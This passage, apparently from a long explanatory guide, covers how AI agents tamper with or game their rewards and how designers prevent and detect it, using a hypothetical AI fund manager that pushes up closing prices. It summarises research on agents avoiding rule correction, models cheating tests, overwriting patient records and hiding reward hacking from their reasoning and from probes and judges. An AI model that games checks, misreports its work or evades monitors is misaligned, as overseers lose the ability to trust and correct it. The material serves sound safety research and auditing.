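instead. It predicts what the world would look like under each plan and scores the prediction with the rule it has now. Rewriting the rule earns nothing, because the calculation never uses the new version. For this to work, the designer has to give the agent the rule in a form it can apply to imagined situations.

Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, tested this in a grid world where the agent could move the words that defined its reward. An ordinary agent changed the rule to reward rocks, which were more plentiful, instead of diamonds. The agent that used the current rule left the words alone. It collected less reward but did much better at gathering diamonds, which was what the designers wanted.

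The method has two versions, which behave very differently when the current rule is wrong. In one version, the agent takes into account that it will follow whatever rule is in force later, so it has a reason to protect its current rule, even from the designer. Everitt and colleagues show that in a grid world where the first rule mistakenly rewarded rocks, the best plan for such an agent is to avoid the person who would correct the rule. In the other version, the agent plans as if it will always follow the current rule. It has no reason to resist the correction, so it accepts the new rule and gathers diamonds. However, it doesn't prepare for a change it could have predicted, and may spend time collecting rocks that it later has to remove.

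At the example fund, this method would stop an agent from gaining by persuading a committee to adopt an easier benchmark, because the agent would judge that plan against the old benchmark. But it wouldn't prevent late buying, because the current rule already rewards a higher closing price.

Everitt and colleagues also discuss basing the reward on what the agent believes about the world instead of on raw readings. A self-driving car that has fooled its own GPS still believes it is far from its destination, so it gets no reward. Likewise, an agent that pushes a share to $20.10 still expects the price to be $20 the next day, so the push does not raise its reward. The designer must be able to read the agent's beliefs correctly. The designer must also train those beliefs to predict well, not to earn reward, because otherwise the agent could choose whichever beliefs raise its reward.

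### Asking about an action the agent did not take

In ordinary training, the action that earns the reward can also be the action that distorts it. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, break this link. At each step, the program draws two actions independently from the same policy. The agent carries out one of them, a. The program asks a supervisor how good the other one, k, would be in the same situation, and receives an answer d̃. It then moves the policy's settings in the direction

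d̃ × ∇θ log πθ(k | s)

so the answer changes how likely the agent is to choose k in future, and not a.

The method assumes that whatever the agent does distorts every answer by the same amount. Suppose an agent at the example fund either buys 100,000 shares or does nothing, with equal probability. An accurate supervisor would give buying −0.025, because the fund overpays by $5,000, or 0.025 percent of its value, and would give doing nothing 0. But when the agent really buys, the fund's return looks better, and the cheerful supervisor adds 0.5 to any answer:

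| What the agent did | Answer about buying | Answer about doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bought | 0.475 | 0.5 |
| Did nothing | −0.025 | 0 |
| Average | 0.225 | 0.25 |

Ordinary training compares 0.475 for buying with 0 for doing nothing, so it makes the agent more likely to buy. Decoupled approval compares the two averages, and the average for doing nothing is higher by 0.025, which is the true difference.

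The assumption is easy to break. After a share has risen, a supervisor may rate buying it more highly but not rate doing nothing any higher. If the price rise adds 0.5 only to answers about buying, the averages are 0.225 for buying and 0 for doing nothing, and training strengthens buying after all. Uesato and colleagues call actions that improve the feedback about themselves "self-aggrandizing", and consider their own assumption too strong for many real settings. A purchase that pushes up the price looks like a clear example of such an action, unless the supervisor judges purchases without seeing how the price moved afterwards.

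They tested the method in REALab, a simulated 3D world that Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) built so that agents could tamper with any feedback they received. The program stores each reward as the distance between two blocks on the floor, and the agent can push or throw the blocks. Moving one block distorts only the next reading, while moving the other distorts every later one.

The agent's task was to collect small apples worth 1 point each, then stand on a sensor that unlocked a door to an apple worth 10. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the reading was ever wrong by more than 10:

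| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward, stored in the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward through a channel the agent can't touch | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with a secure channel had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6 percent tampering rate probably reflects accidental bumps. Decoupled approval had the same rate. But most of the improvement came from using approval at all, which cut tampering from 78 to 18 percent. Approval already reflects an action's future effects, so the researchers trained the approval agents to consider only the current step. These agents had no reason to look for blocks, although they used any they came across.

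The supervisor in this experiment was a neural network trained on the true rewards, so its answers were unusually good. The agents took about 100 million steps in the simulation, and no human could answer that many questions. People may also find it hard to judge an action whose results they never see.

### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed the combination of short-sighted training and approval further. MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. An ordinary agent learns to take the action with the highest total of present and future rewards. A MONA agent learns to take the one with the highest

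rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

where rᴵ is the immediate reward for action a in state s. The approval, rᴬ, is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing what the action led to.

MONA targets reward hacks that need at least two steps, such as disabling a sensor and then exploiting the gap. Under MONA, disabling the sensor earns no credit for what the agent gains afterwards. The researchers compared it with ordinary training in three settings:

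- **Writing tests and code.** A Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, earning rewards for valid tests and for passing them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests. MONA earned less measured reward, but its programs did better on tests the model hadn't written.
- **Reviewing loans.** The same model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly. Ordinary training taught the model to hint at nationality through the tone of the summary, which a monitor missed. With MONA, changing the nationality didn't affect the decisions.
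- **Blocking a camera.** In a grid world called Camera Dropbox, an agent should push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it does. Ordinary training taught the agent to block the camera with one box and then push in both. With MONA it pushed in one.

The researchers gave both methods the same rewards, so the difference in results came from how far ahead each method optimized. But they designed all three settings to contain a two-step hack, and in the coding task they told the model to be a bad programmer so that training had room to improve it.

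The results depended heavily on how the overseer formed its approval. In another version of the loan task, a frozen copy of the model finished each application, and approval depended on how well the copy's decision scored. The hidden hints came back, because they helped the frozen copy too. Farquhar and colleagues therefore want approval to depend on whether a plan looks good in advance. Even asking outside experts can go wrong. Traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden hint and correctly forecast a high score, without mentioning that nobody wanted the model to use nationality.

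In a follow-up, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) tested approval from an overseer that had to be trained. Heath first checked the original project's released data, in which ordinary training led to hacking 91.5 percent of the time and MONA never did. MONA with perfect approval behaved as intended 99.9 percent of the time. Heath then replaced the perfect approval with two simple classifiers, one that estimated the chance of good behaviour and one that estimated the chance of hacking. The best agent trained this way never hacked, but it did the task properly only 11.9 percent of the time.

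The safety implications are unclear, because an agent that can barely push a box has little chance to block a camera. The agents trained for at most about 3,000 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most results come from a single run. Longer training might produce a competent agent or bring the hacking back.

MONA could make things worse at the example fund. If the immediate reward is the day's closing mark, a late purchase raises it in a single step, and a short-sighted agent ignores the next morning's fall because its d is zero. The designer would have to remove the mark from the immediate reward and have the overseer approve each order before the close. MONA then helps against longer schemes. In Mizuta's simulated pump-and-dump, the early purchases were profitable only when the agent sold later, so a MONA agent would learn to make them only if the overseer approved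 them.

The drawback of MONA is that the agent can't learn good plans its overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. They therefore didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025.

### When the agent works on the overseer

Decoupled approval and MONA both replace a number the agent can move with the approval of a judge, whom the agent may also be able to influence. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later rewards, but it still has an incentive to influence the approval of its current action. An agent that has learned to win people over, as the models studied by Wen and colleagues did, could do that with a single persuasive message.

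How much this matters depends on how much the overseer has to rely on the agent's word. An order to buy 100,000 shares at 3:55 p.m. on 31 March looks odd because of its timing, whatever the agent says about it. But whether a loan should be valued at 98 instead of 96 depends on the borrower's prospects, which the overseer may know about only from the agent. Asking the agent to explain itself could help the overseer understand, but Farquhar and colleagues note that it also makes one-step hacks more likely.

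Some overseers won't need persuading to approve an order that moves the closing price. A head of trading whose bonus depends on that price has the same reason to approve the order as the agent has to place it.

### Scoring at the price without the agent's orders

Path-specific objectives, which reward an agent only for effects that don't pass through a chosen part of the world, need no approval from anyone. To score an action a, the designer calculates

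U(a, Z(ā))

where Z is the part of the world that the agent shouldn't use, and Z(ā) is the value it would have taken under some default action ā. The score U counts everything else that a did. At the example fund, Z is the closing price and ā is placing no order.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way, and the agent can push that person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in, while an agent scored as if the person had stayed put takes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, though, this second agent takes the short way. A fund manager scored like this could still respond to a price that somebody else had moved.

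The designer also has to decide how to estimate Z(ā). The simplest choice is to leave Z at its starting value, but this works badly for share prices. Suppose good news lifts the example share from $20 to $20.30, and the agent then buys 100,000 more shares at an average of $20.35, which raises the close to $20.40. Here is the quarter's score under three ways of valuing the shares:

| Price used for the score | With the late order | Without it |
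|---|---|---|
| Actual close | $405,000 | $300,000 |
| Price at the start of the quarter, $20 | −$35,000 | $0 |
| Close without the order, $20.30 | $295,000 | $300,000 |

Valuing the agent's shares at the starting price removes its reason to push the price up, but also removes any reward for picking a good share. Valuing them at what the closing price would have been without the agent's order keeps that reward and deducts the $5,000 the agent overpaid.

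This method also removes the gain from postponing a sale. If the agent sells 50,000 shares just before the quarter ends, its score falls only by the $1,250 the fund loses by selling below $20. Waiting until the next morning would not improve the score, because the fund would lose the same amount then.

Outside a simulator, the designer has to estimate the agent's price impact, and an estimate 20 percent too low still leaves an impatient agent a strong reason to buy. Experiments can't fully solve this because, as Farquhar and colleagues point out, they can't alone identify how much of the result came through one particular path when an action has effects over several time steps. If the agent has traded all quarter, the designer must also decide whether to remove the impact of all its orders or only the last afternoon's. Removing the impact of all of them is more thorough, but nobody can say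 with much confidence what the market would have looked like without a large fund.

Removing the incentive doesn't always remove the effect. In a simulation of a content recommender, Farquhar and colleagues scored the system as if users' tastes hadn't responded to it. Tastes then drifted more slowly, with no real loss of accuracy. But they still drifted, because users became more interested in whatever they saw, even when the recommendations were random.

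Everitt and colleagues apply a similar idea to the scoring rule. They score the agent by the rule people would have chosen if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless policy. At the fund, this is the benchmark the committee would have picked without the agent's messages. Unlike an agent that uses only today's rule, an agent scored this way can prepare for corrections the designer was going to make anyway. But it may ignore a correction that people made only because of something it did.

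### Combining the methods

Since each method leaves some routes open, a designer will usually need more than one:

| Method | What the designer must know | What it gives up | Routes still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line bonus with penalties | How much the agent values later pay | People want more salary for the risk | All four, if the agent is impatient |
| Random reading date | How long a push lasts | A steadier average, and a date investors know in advance | Lasting pushes, estimates, false information, changes to the rule |
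| Current-reward-function optimization | The rule, in a form the agent can apply to its plans | Preparation for changes to the rule | Prices, estimates, false information |
| Decoupled approval | How good an action would be if the agent took it | About 7 percent of the return in REALab | Any of the four, if it makes one action look better than the others |
| MONA | How useful each step will be, before seeing the result | Good plans that the overseer can't follow | Any of the four that works in one step, including persuading the overseer |
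| Price without the agent's orders | The agent's price impact | Credit for improving a company, if that raises the price | Estimates, false information, changes to the rule |

An AI portfolio manager might trade listed shares, propose values for private loans and write to the committee that chooses its benchmark. Its designer could value the shares at an estimate of what the closing price would have been without the agent's orders, hold back the reward on each loan until the borrower repays or defaults, and judge each plan against the benchmark in force when the agent made it. These calculations all rely on records of what the agent traded and what the borrowers paid, so false records could still distort the reward. The designer should get those records directly from the broker and the borrowers' banks, as an outside valuer should.

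## How to check whether a score has been moved

No valuation method or reward rule prevents every way of influencing a score, so a designer also has to check whether an agent is influencing its own. This is easiest before release, when the designer controls the agent's environment and can rerun the same day as often as necessary. After release, the designer mostly has to rely on records, as the researchers who studied fund managers did.

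### Switching the influence off

The basic test compares two versions of the same simulated market. In one, the agent's orders affect its score as they would in real use. In the other, the designer removes that effect and changes nothing else. In the second version of the example fund, the agent would still pay the higher prices its buying causes, but the program would value its shares at what the closing price would have been without its orders. Mizuta's experiment switched off price impact altogether. That also makes buying cheaper, so it's harder to tell why an agent behaves differently.

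The designer trains one copy of the agent in each version, then compares the copies' trades and their results on a second measure that neither can influence. For a fund, this could be the value of its shares and cash a few days after the reporting date. Suppose the copy that can influence its score buys 125,000 shares on the last afternoon of the quarter and the other copy buys none. The first copy's score is $132,812.50 higher, but a day later its fund is worth $7,812.50 less. If both measures had been higher, the first copy would probably have found a better way to trade.

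Training one agent and running it in both versions isn't enough. A policy that tends to buy late may keep doing so after the designer cuts the link, because nothing it can observe has changed. A tester who saw the same behaviour in both versions might wrongly conclude that the score hadn't influenced it.

Results also vary between training runs. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small language model on coding problems with a loophole in the grader. On their easiest set of problems, the model learned to use the loophole in 60 percent of runs. A developer who trained one copy would have missed the problem 40 percent of the time, and one who trained three copies would have missed it about 6 percent of the time. Rare behaviour takes many trials to find. The model that Denison and colleagues studied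 tampered with its reward in about 0.14 percent of trials. At that rate, 100 trials have only a 13 percent chance of catching it, and about 2,200 are needed for a 95 percent chance.

Cheating is easier to recognise on tasks that no honest agent can pass. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, wrote 20 small programming tasks, each with five tests, one of which contradicted the written specification. They told the agents to follow the specification and leave the test file alone. Afterwards they restored the original tests, so an agent that passed the contradictory one must have written code just for that test. Two Claude models never cheated in the main experiment, but GPT-5.6 Sol did in 86 percent of episodes. GPT-5.6 Sol never chose a shortcut in a separate questionnaire about workplace dilemmas, so asking a model what it would do cannot replace this kind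 of test.

For an agent that values loans, the designer could mix in old loans whose repayments are already known. The agent must not be able to look up the outcomes, and the designer should compare its valuations with those a careful valuer could have made from the information available at the time.

### Incentives that training has not yet uncovered

An agent that passes may have had no reason to move its score, or it may not have discovered how. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) distinguish these cases in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. An incentive is present if a behaviour would raise the score. It is revealed if the learner would pick up the behaviour given enough capacity and training, and pursued if the learner does it. A present incentive that is not revealed is hidden, and a small change in the training method can reveal it.

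One experiment used a program that predicts two numbers. Both are zero on average, so the best prediction is zero for each. But predicting more than 0.5 for one of them makes the other less variable at the next step, and therefore easier to predict. The program didn't learn this trick under ordinary training, which corrected only the current error. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs several copies at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. The program now often learned the trick, even though the measure of success hadn't changed, because selection favoured copies that had made their later predictions easier.

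Training several policies and keeping the best can also favor those that move the score. Suppose a reward gives a fund's policies no reason to buy late in the quarter, but one of them happens to do so. That policy has an advantage if the developer picks the one with the highest quarterly return. The on-and-off comparison should therefore cover the whole process that produces the released agent, and the designer should repeat the comparison whenever that process changes.

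Krueger and colleagues also tried moving each copy to a different environment at every step, so that it couldn't benefit from changes it had made earlier. This worked in their simple tests but not in a simulated news recommender.

### What to look for once the agent is at work

A price the agent pushed up should fall after the scoring date, as it did in the original studies of mutual funds. An auditor can subtract the next day's return from the return on the scoring date and compare the result with the same difference on ordinary days.

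If the reward jumps at a threshold, the auditor should also look for too few results just below it and too many just above. In one test in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), Qwen3.6-27B had a target for patient satisfaction. It overwrote the patients' records several times, raising the lowest scores from 80–84 to 90–93. When its instructions demanded the result outright, the same model honestly reported that it fell short. A designer should therefore test an agent with incentives as well as direct orders.

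Suppose an agent's results include 60 in a narrow band just above the threshold and 25 in an equal band just below. If a result were equally likely to land in either band, the two counts would typically differ by about √85, or 9, so luck alone would rarely produce a difference of 35. But an honest agent might also produce this pattern if it stops working once it passes. The auditor can check whether the results just above the threshold also hold up on the second measure.

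Distortion should be larger where the agent has more to gain. Fund researchers had to rely on existing differences, such as a fund's position in the rankings. A designer with many agents can create the difference by rewarding a random half on the quarter-end closing price and the other half on a 30-day average price. If only the agents rewarded on the closing price show reversals, the reward rule is almost certainly the cause.

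For assets without a market price, the auditor compares the agent's valuations with later sale prices. Honest valuers miss in both directions, so the auditor looks for errors that lean one way. If a typical error is 4 points and errors are independent, it takes about 31 sales to reliably detect an average bias of 2 points. The agent shouldn't choose which assets to sell, because it could sell the ones it had valued fairly and keep the rest. The auditor also has to allow for news that arrived between the valuation and the sale.

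These checks may all miss a change to the scoring code. To find one, the designer needs a full history of edits and a protected copy of the code for rerunning the scores. Language models can help to read the edits. In tests by Wang and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 located 84 percent of planted tampering and wrongly flagged 9 percent of the harmless edits. A small Qwen model they had trained for the job located 83 percent of the tampering but flagged 81 percent of the harmless edits, so it was useless as an auditor.

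### How many scoring dates it takes

A reversal is hard to see when prices move a lot anyway. Suppose a fund's value normally varies by σ percent a day, each day is independent, and the agent pushes the closing mark up by m percent. The push adds m to the return on the scoring date and subtracts about m from the next, so the difference between the two returns rises by 2m. The noise in that difference is √2 × σ. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the push, using a test that gives a false alarm 5 percent of the time, an auditor needs about

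n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2σ² / (2m)² ≈ 3.9 × (σ/m)²

scoring dates. The example fund's purchase of 125,000 shares lifts the mark by 0.625 percent:

| Push to the mark | Dates needed if daily noise is 1% | Dates needed if daily noise is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.625% | 10 | 3 |
| 0.5% | 16 | 4 |
| 0.1% | about 390 | about 98 |

An auditor would have to wait two and a half years for ten quarter-ends, and almost a century for 390. The easiest way to reduce the number of dates needed is to subtract the return of a similar portfolio that the agent doesn't control. If this halves the noise, the auditor needs only a quarter as many dates.

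Pooling results across agents helps if their noise is independent. With 100 such agents, four quarter-ends are enough to detect an average push of 0.1 percent. But the portfolios of agents that hold similar shares rise and fall together. If the correlation between any two agents' noise is just 0.1, detecting the same push with 100 agents takes about 43 quarter-ends.

More frequent scoring also cuts the wait for 390 dates, to about 33 years with monthly scoring and about a year and a half with daily scoring. However, if an agent pushes up every close by the same amount, the push causes no fall from one close to the next, so the auditor would have to compare each close with the next morning's price. In a simulator, the designer doesn't have to wait, because they can rerun the day without the agent's orders.

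A positive test is weak evidence against any particular agent. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 agents push their marks and the test has 80 percent power, so it catches 16 of them. It also wrongly flags about 25 honest agents with an apparent rise and fall, so most flagged agents are innocent. Someone should look at a flagged agent's orders before anyone changes its reward.

### A penalty that reached the model's reasoning

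If designers penalise the signs that an agent has moved its score, the agent may learn to hide them. Google did this by accident when a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to a model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) examines a small training run that didn't feed into any released model. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning during the run, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

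If we assume that the number of shortcuts grew in line with the signs of hacking, these figures imply 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. The number that the model mentioned would fall from about 89 to 80, while the number it took silently would rise from 11 to 46. Someone who counted suspicious words would have seen an improvement even though the model was taking more shortcuts.

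In a comparable run after Google hid the model's reasoning from the process that set the reward, the model mentioned hacking at about the same rate throughout. Comparing the runs with and without this change suggests that the penalty caused the model's silence about hacking.

A model's written reasoning is worth protecting because it helps to catch cheating. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers used GPT-4o to read a more advanced model's reasoning during training. This detected reward hacking much more reliably than monitoring only the model's actions and outputs.

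Reasoning can also become misleading without any direct penalty. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) found that as training rewarded models for breaking their written principles, the models increasingly argued that their actions were justified. A monitor that reads such an argument may accept it.

### Which monitors worked in training

Wong and colleagues studied what happens when developers put a monitor into training on purpose. They used the model Qwen3-4B, without written reasoning, and ran each experiment ten times, each time with the training data in a different order. In the coding environment, a program graded the model's answer by calling a function named run_tests. The model could define its own function with that name, which replaced the real one and passed any answer. In two other environments, the model could earn reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis or by filling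 a biography with invented facts.

One monitor was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, and the other was a judge, a separate language model that reads the answer. When either one flagged an answer, the model lost reward. In most runs on the coding problems, the model still learned to cheat. Models trained against the judge began to surround their cheating with reassuring text. Explanations after the code appeared in 29 percent of these models' hacks, compared with 5 percent when there was no monitor. Models trained against the probe first found hacks that it missed, and later their internal activity shifted so that the probe missed more.

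The researchers then varied the monitor and the training:

| Change | Result on the coding problems |
|---|---|
| Small or infrequent penalties | Did not reduce cheating |
| Double penalty, in proportion to the probe's score | Less cheating, but 40 percent of runs ended up producing almost only wrong answers |
| Dropping flagged answers from training | With a probe, no shift in internal activity, but some cheating continued; no benefit with a judge |
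| A more capable judge | Less cheating, and 19.4 percent of problems solved after training instead of 12.7 |
| A probe trained on examples of this exact hack | Stopped cheating when the data order matched its examples; with new orders, cheating was still low but models learned to evade the probe |
| Easier problems, no monitor | 60 percent of runs cheated instead of 100 percent |

A monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it worked. Wong and colleagues built artificial monitors that were right only 70 or 90 percent of the time but made their mistakes at random. These monitors did at least as well as the real ones, because there was no pattern in the mistakes for the model to learn.

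The rewards help to explain why easier problems reduce cheating. An answer earned 0.5 points for running and 3 more for passing the tests, and a flagged answer lost 3. With a monitor that is right 90 percent of the time, a cheating answer earns 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 points on average. An honest attempt with a 35 percent chance of success earns 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25. In general, honest work pays better if the monitor's accuracy is above

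1 − s/2

where s is the chance of solving the problem honestly. On the hardest problems, the untrained model's success rate was 20 percent, so the monitor would have to be right more than 90 percent of the time. On the easiest, the rate was 49 percent, and about 76 percent accuracy would do.

Combining several improvements worked well in some cases. In the medical environment, an improved judge cut the rate of sycophantic answers by 23 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole. In the biography environment, an improved judge cut invention by 86 points, but an improved probe cut it by only 9. These results come from one small model and loopholes the researchers already understood. A larger model might evade its monitor in ways that are harder to spot.

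### How this differs from fining a trader

A trader who might be fined faces a similar calculation. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš estimated that regulators miss more than 300 manipulated closing prices for each one they prosecute. If a trader's chance of punishment were that low, the fine for a manipulation worth $188,000, like the earlier example with contracts, would have to be about $60 million to make it unprofitable on average. Regulators rarely impose fines that large on a single trader, so better surveillance is usually more practical. Ozer and Nti cite research on crime that found the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment.

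After the SEC and the press took an interest in pumping, some of it seems to have moved to sister funds and ordinary month-ends. Traders learn about a regulator's methods from occasional cases, but a model in training may meet its monitor in thousands of episodes and receive a reward that reflects the result each time. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) argues that more training can therefore make an agent less safe, because it gets better at evading the monitor and so becomes less likely to incur the same penalty.

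Telling an agent that someone is watching may not help much. Ozer and Nti told some agents that a human auditor would review every change to their files, but the effect on cheating wasn't statistically significant after they corrected for testing several hypotheses. In a follow-up with seven models, they instead told agents that the specification takes priority if a test contradicts it, and no cheating occurred in any of the 280 episodes. Some of the agents may have misinterpreted an ambiguous instruction, so a designer should check the instructions before adding a penalty. Clearer instructions can't help a policy that only reads prices and places orders, so its designer has to change the reward.

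### Correcting a score without teaching evasion

Suppose an audit finds that an agent raised the example fund's close from $20 to $20.125 on 31 March. The fund can recalculate its return at $20, take back any bonus and compensate investors who bought in at the inflated value. This corrects one score but doesn't change the agent's policy, so the designer should also stop the agent from trading near the close until the cause is clear.

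Training the agent on the corrected score is a bigger step, because the agent can then learn from the correction. This is reasonable if the correction's errors are small and the same correction applies to every quarter, whether or not anything looked suspicious. If the correction applies only when a detector raises an alarm, the agent can also get a higher score by avoiding the alarm. It might spread its purchases over two afternoons instead of one, or hold back sales.

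Rejecting agents that fail an audit can leave a developer with agents whose manipulation the detector misses. Suppose a developer trains 20 policies, of which 18 push the price openly, one pushes it in a way the detector misses, and one is honest. After the developer rejects the 18, a policy picked at random from the remaining two has a 50 percent chance of being the one that secretly pushes the price. An audit that finds 18 bad policies out of 20 is a reason to fix the reward and start again, preferably from a version of the agent that hadn't yet learned to push the price.

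The designer then needs a detector that wasn't used in training or selection. A second language model may not be different enough. In the first three judge-monitored runs by Wong and colleagues, the accuracy of the judge used in training dropped by 43 percent, and the accuracy of three judges not used in training dropped by 30 to 34 percent. It's safer to use a different kind of evidence that a persuasive explanation can't change, such as the price on the morning after a scoring date or the cash from a later sale. The designer should keep those results out of the reward and record each time they influence which agent is deployed.
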